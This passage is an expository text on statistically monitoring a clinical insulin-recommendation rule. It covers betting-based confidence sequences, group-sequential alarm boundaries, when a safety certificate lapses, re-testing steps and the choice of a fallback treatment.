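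A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all valid at once, no matter how often or how long anyone checks. The betting bound used earlier for held-out patients extends directly to this setting because its limit on the gambler's winnings holds throughout the game. The clinic can therefore check after every patient. To test whether the loss is at most 0.10, suppose the gambler starts with one unit and bets that the loss is really 0.15. Each event multiplies the wealth by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each patient without an event multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With 18 events in the first 100 patients, the wealth is 13.6, and with 19 it is 21.6. Repeating such bets for every possible value of the loss and keeping the values not yet ruled out gives the confidence sequence.

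The table shows how many events would raise the alarm. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming figures are approximate.

| Month | Patients so far | Events expected | One-look test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 40 | 43 | 50 | 44 |
| 6 | 600 | 60 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 120 | 138 | 145 | 140 | 155 |

If the true loss were 0.20, the clinic would expect 20 events in the first month. That would be enough to trigger the Pocock and betting alarms, while the O'Brien–Fleming alarm would probably take about another month. Early sensitivity usually matters more when monitoring for harm. If the true loss is 0.12, a gambler who bets only on 0.15 tends to lose money and may never raise the alarm. Dividing the stake among several bets, some on smaller excesses, solves this but makes the alarm slightly slower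 for larger ones.

Trials can use the same kind of boundary. *Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring*, a guide to the statistical software package gsDesign, works through a trial with 1,148 patients and five annual analyses of deaths. The design allots 10% error to a Pocock-type harm boundary. If the treatment has no effect, the trial stops for harm only about 4% of the time, because most such trials first cross a separate boundary for futility, which indicates little prospect of showing a benefit. If the treatment cuts the death rate by a quarter, the chance of stopping for harm is 0.04%. For rare events, the guide schedules analyses by the number of deaths (after 6, 23 and 40 in one example) rather than by the calendar.

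The guide also discusses FDA's 2025 draft guidance on survival in cancer trials, which distinguishes detecting a signal of harm from ruling out an unacceptable amount of harm. The same distinction applies to the clinic, where twelve events in the first 100 patients would trigger none of the alarms in the table but would not be evidence that the loss is below 0.10.

Alarms come later when outcomes take time to appear. If the adverse loss is measured over 24 weeks, the clinic has complete results for its first 300 patients only after about eight and a half months, by which time another 550 have started treatment. An earlier signal, such as low readings in the first four weeks, is worth monitoring alongside the certified outcome.

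### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to one rule, one population, one way of delivering care and one way of recording events. If any of these changes, the rule may still be safe, but the old data no longer prove it, so the certificate lapses.

A change in the patients is the easiest to notice, because the clinic can compare new patients' characteristics with those of the certified population every month without waiting for outcomes. If only the mix of patients has changed, reweighting the old data may be enough. Unrecorded changes, such as when a nearby hospital closes and sends over its sicker patients, will show up only in the outcomes.

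A change in care can invalidate a certificate even if the patients stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained their system on inpatients who all ate standard hospital meals, and they caution that diet and exercise would have to be taken into account outside hospital. A certificate based on inpatient data would therefore no longer hold if the system were moved to outpatients. A new drug taken alongside insulin, or a change in how often doctors follow the recommendations, could also invalidate it. Some changes are too large to adjust for. The INSPIRE trials on abdominal and skin infections excluded all data from January 2020 to July 2022 because of the pandemic.

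Better recording can look like greater harm. Suppose a clinic's tolerance is a low reading in 10% of patients. Finger-prick tests find low readings in 8% of patients, and the clinic then switches to continuous monitors, which find them in 12%. The alarm may sound although nobody is worse off. The old certificate was valid only for low readings that finger-prick tests catch, so the clinic has to decide whether its tolerance was meant for those or for all low readings. Worse recording is more dangerous because it can keep the alarm from sounding when harm has increased.

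Any change to the rule, even to a single cut-off, creates a different rule that needs its own test, in addition to any required regulatory approval.

### Re-testing, and what to return to

A clinic can re-test a rule on the patients it treats, provided that it plans the test as carefully as the first one.

1. Fix the start date, the definition of an event, τ, α and the number of patients before anyone sees the new outcomes. Use a group-sequential boundary or a confidence sequence if there will be more than one look.
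2. Include every patient for whom the software made a recommendation, whether or not the doctor followed it. Leaving out the overrides would bias the result, since doctors override for a reason.
3. If an ethics committee agrees, keep assigning a small random share of patients to usual care. Without them, the clinic cannot tell whether a rise in events comes from the rule or would have happened anyway.
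4. Check a sample of records for missed events, and count missing outcomes cautiously.
5. Compute the upper bound. With τ = 0.10, α = 0.10 and a single look, 1,000 patients under rule-guided care can have at most 87 events. The earlier test on 1,000 held-out trial patients required an estimated loss of at most 8%, compared with 8.7% here, because every patient now counts.
6. If the rule fails, or the alarm sounds first, stop making recommendations for new patients and put them on the fallback treatment. Review patients already on treatment one by one, since switching a stable patient to another insulin carries its own risks. Test any repaired rule on patients who played no part in the repair.

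This test's result applies to the rule as doctors use it, so the clinic needs to test again if doctors begin to follow the rule much more or less often.

Standard care may also exceed τ, although it is often used as the fallback because it is assumed to be safe. In the earlier example, 12% of patients on lispro mix and 7% on glargine have a low reading. If doctors deciding without the rule give lispro mix to 70% of patients, the rate under standard care is 10.5%, above the tolerance of 10%. Giving every new patient glargine would be a better fallback on this measure, though HbA1c may improve less. In the PETRUSHKA trial, the tool would have passed at a tolerance of 13% on the data analysed, while the estimated rate under usual care was 16%.

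Suspending a rule can therefore increase harm. If a rule's loss has risen to 11% and standard care's is 13%, returning to standard care causes two more events per 100 patients. The plan should name the fallback in advance and give an upper bound on its adverse loss, calculated from a trial's control arm or the randomised share in step 3. It should also require comparing the rule with the fallback before switching permanently. If no available treatment meets the tolerance, the clinic should use the least harmful acceptable option and tell its safety committee that the limit is not being met.
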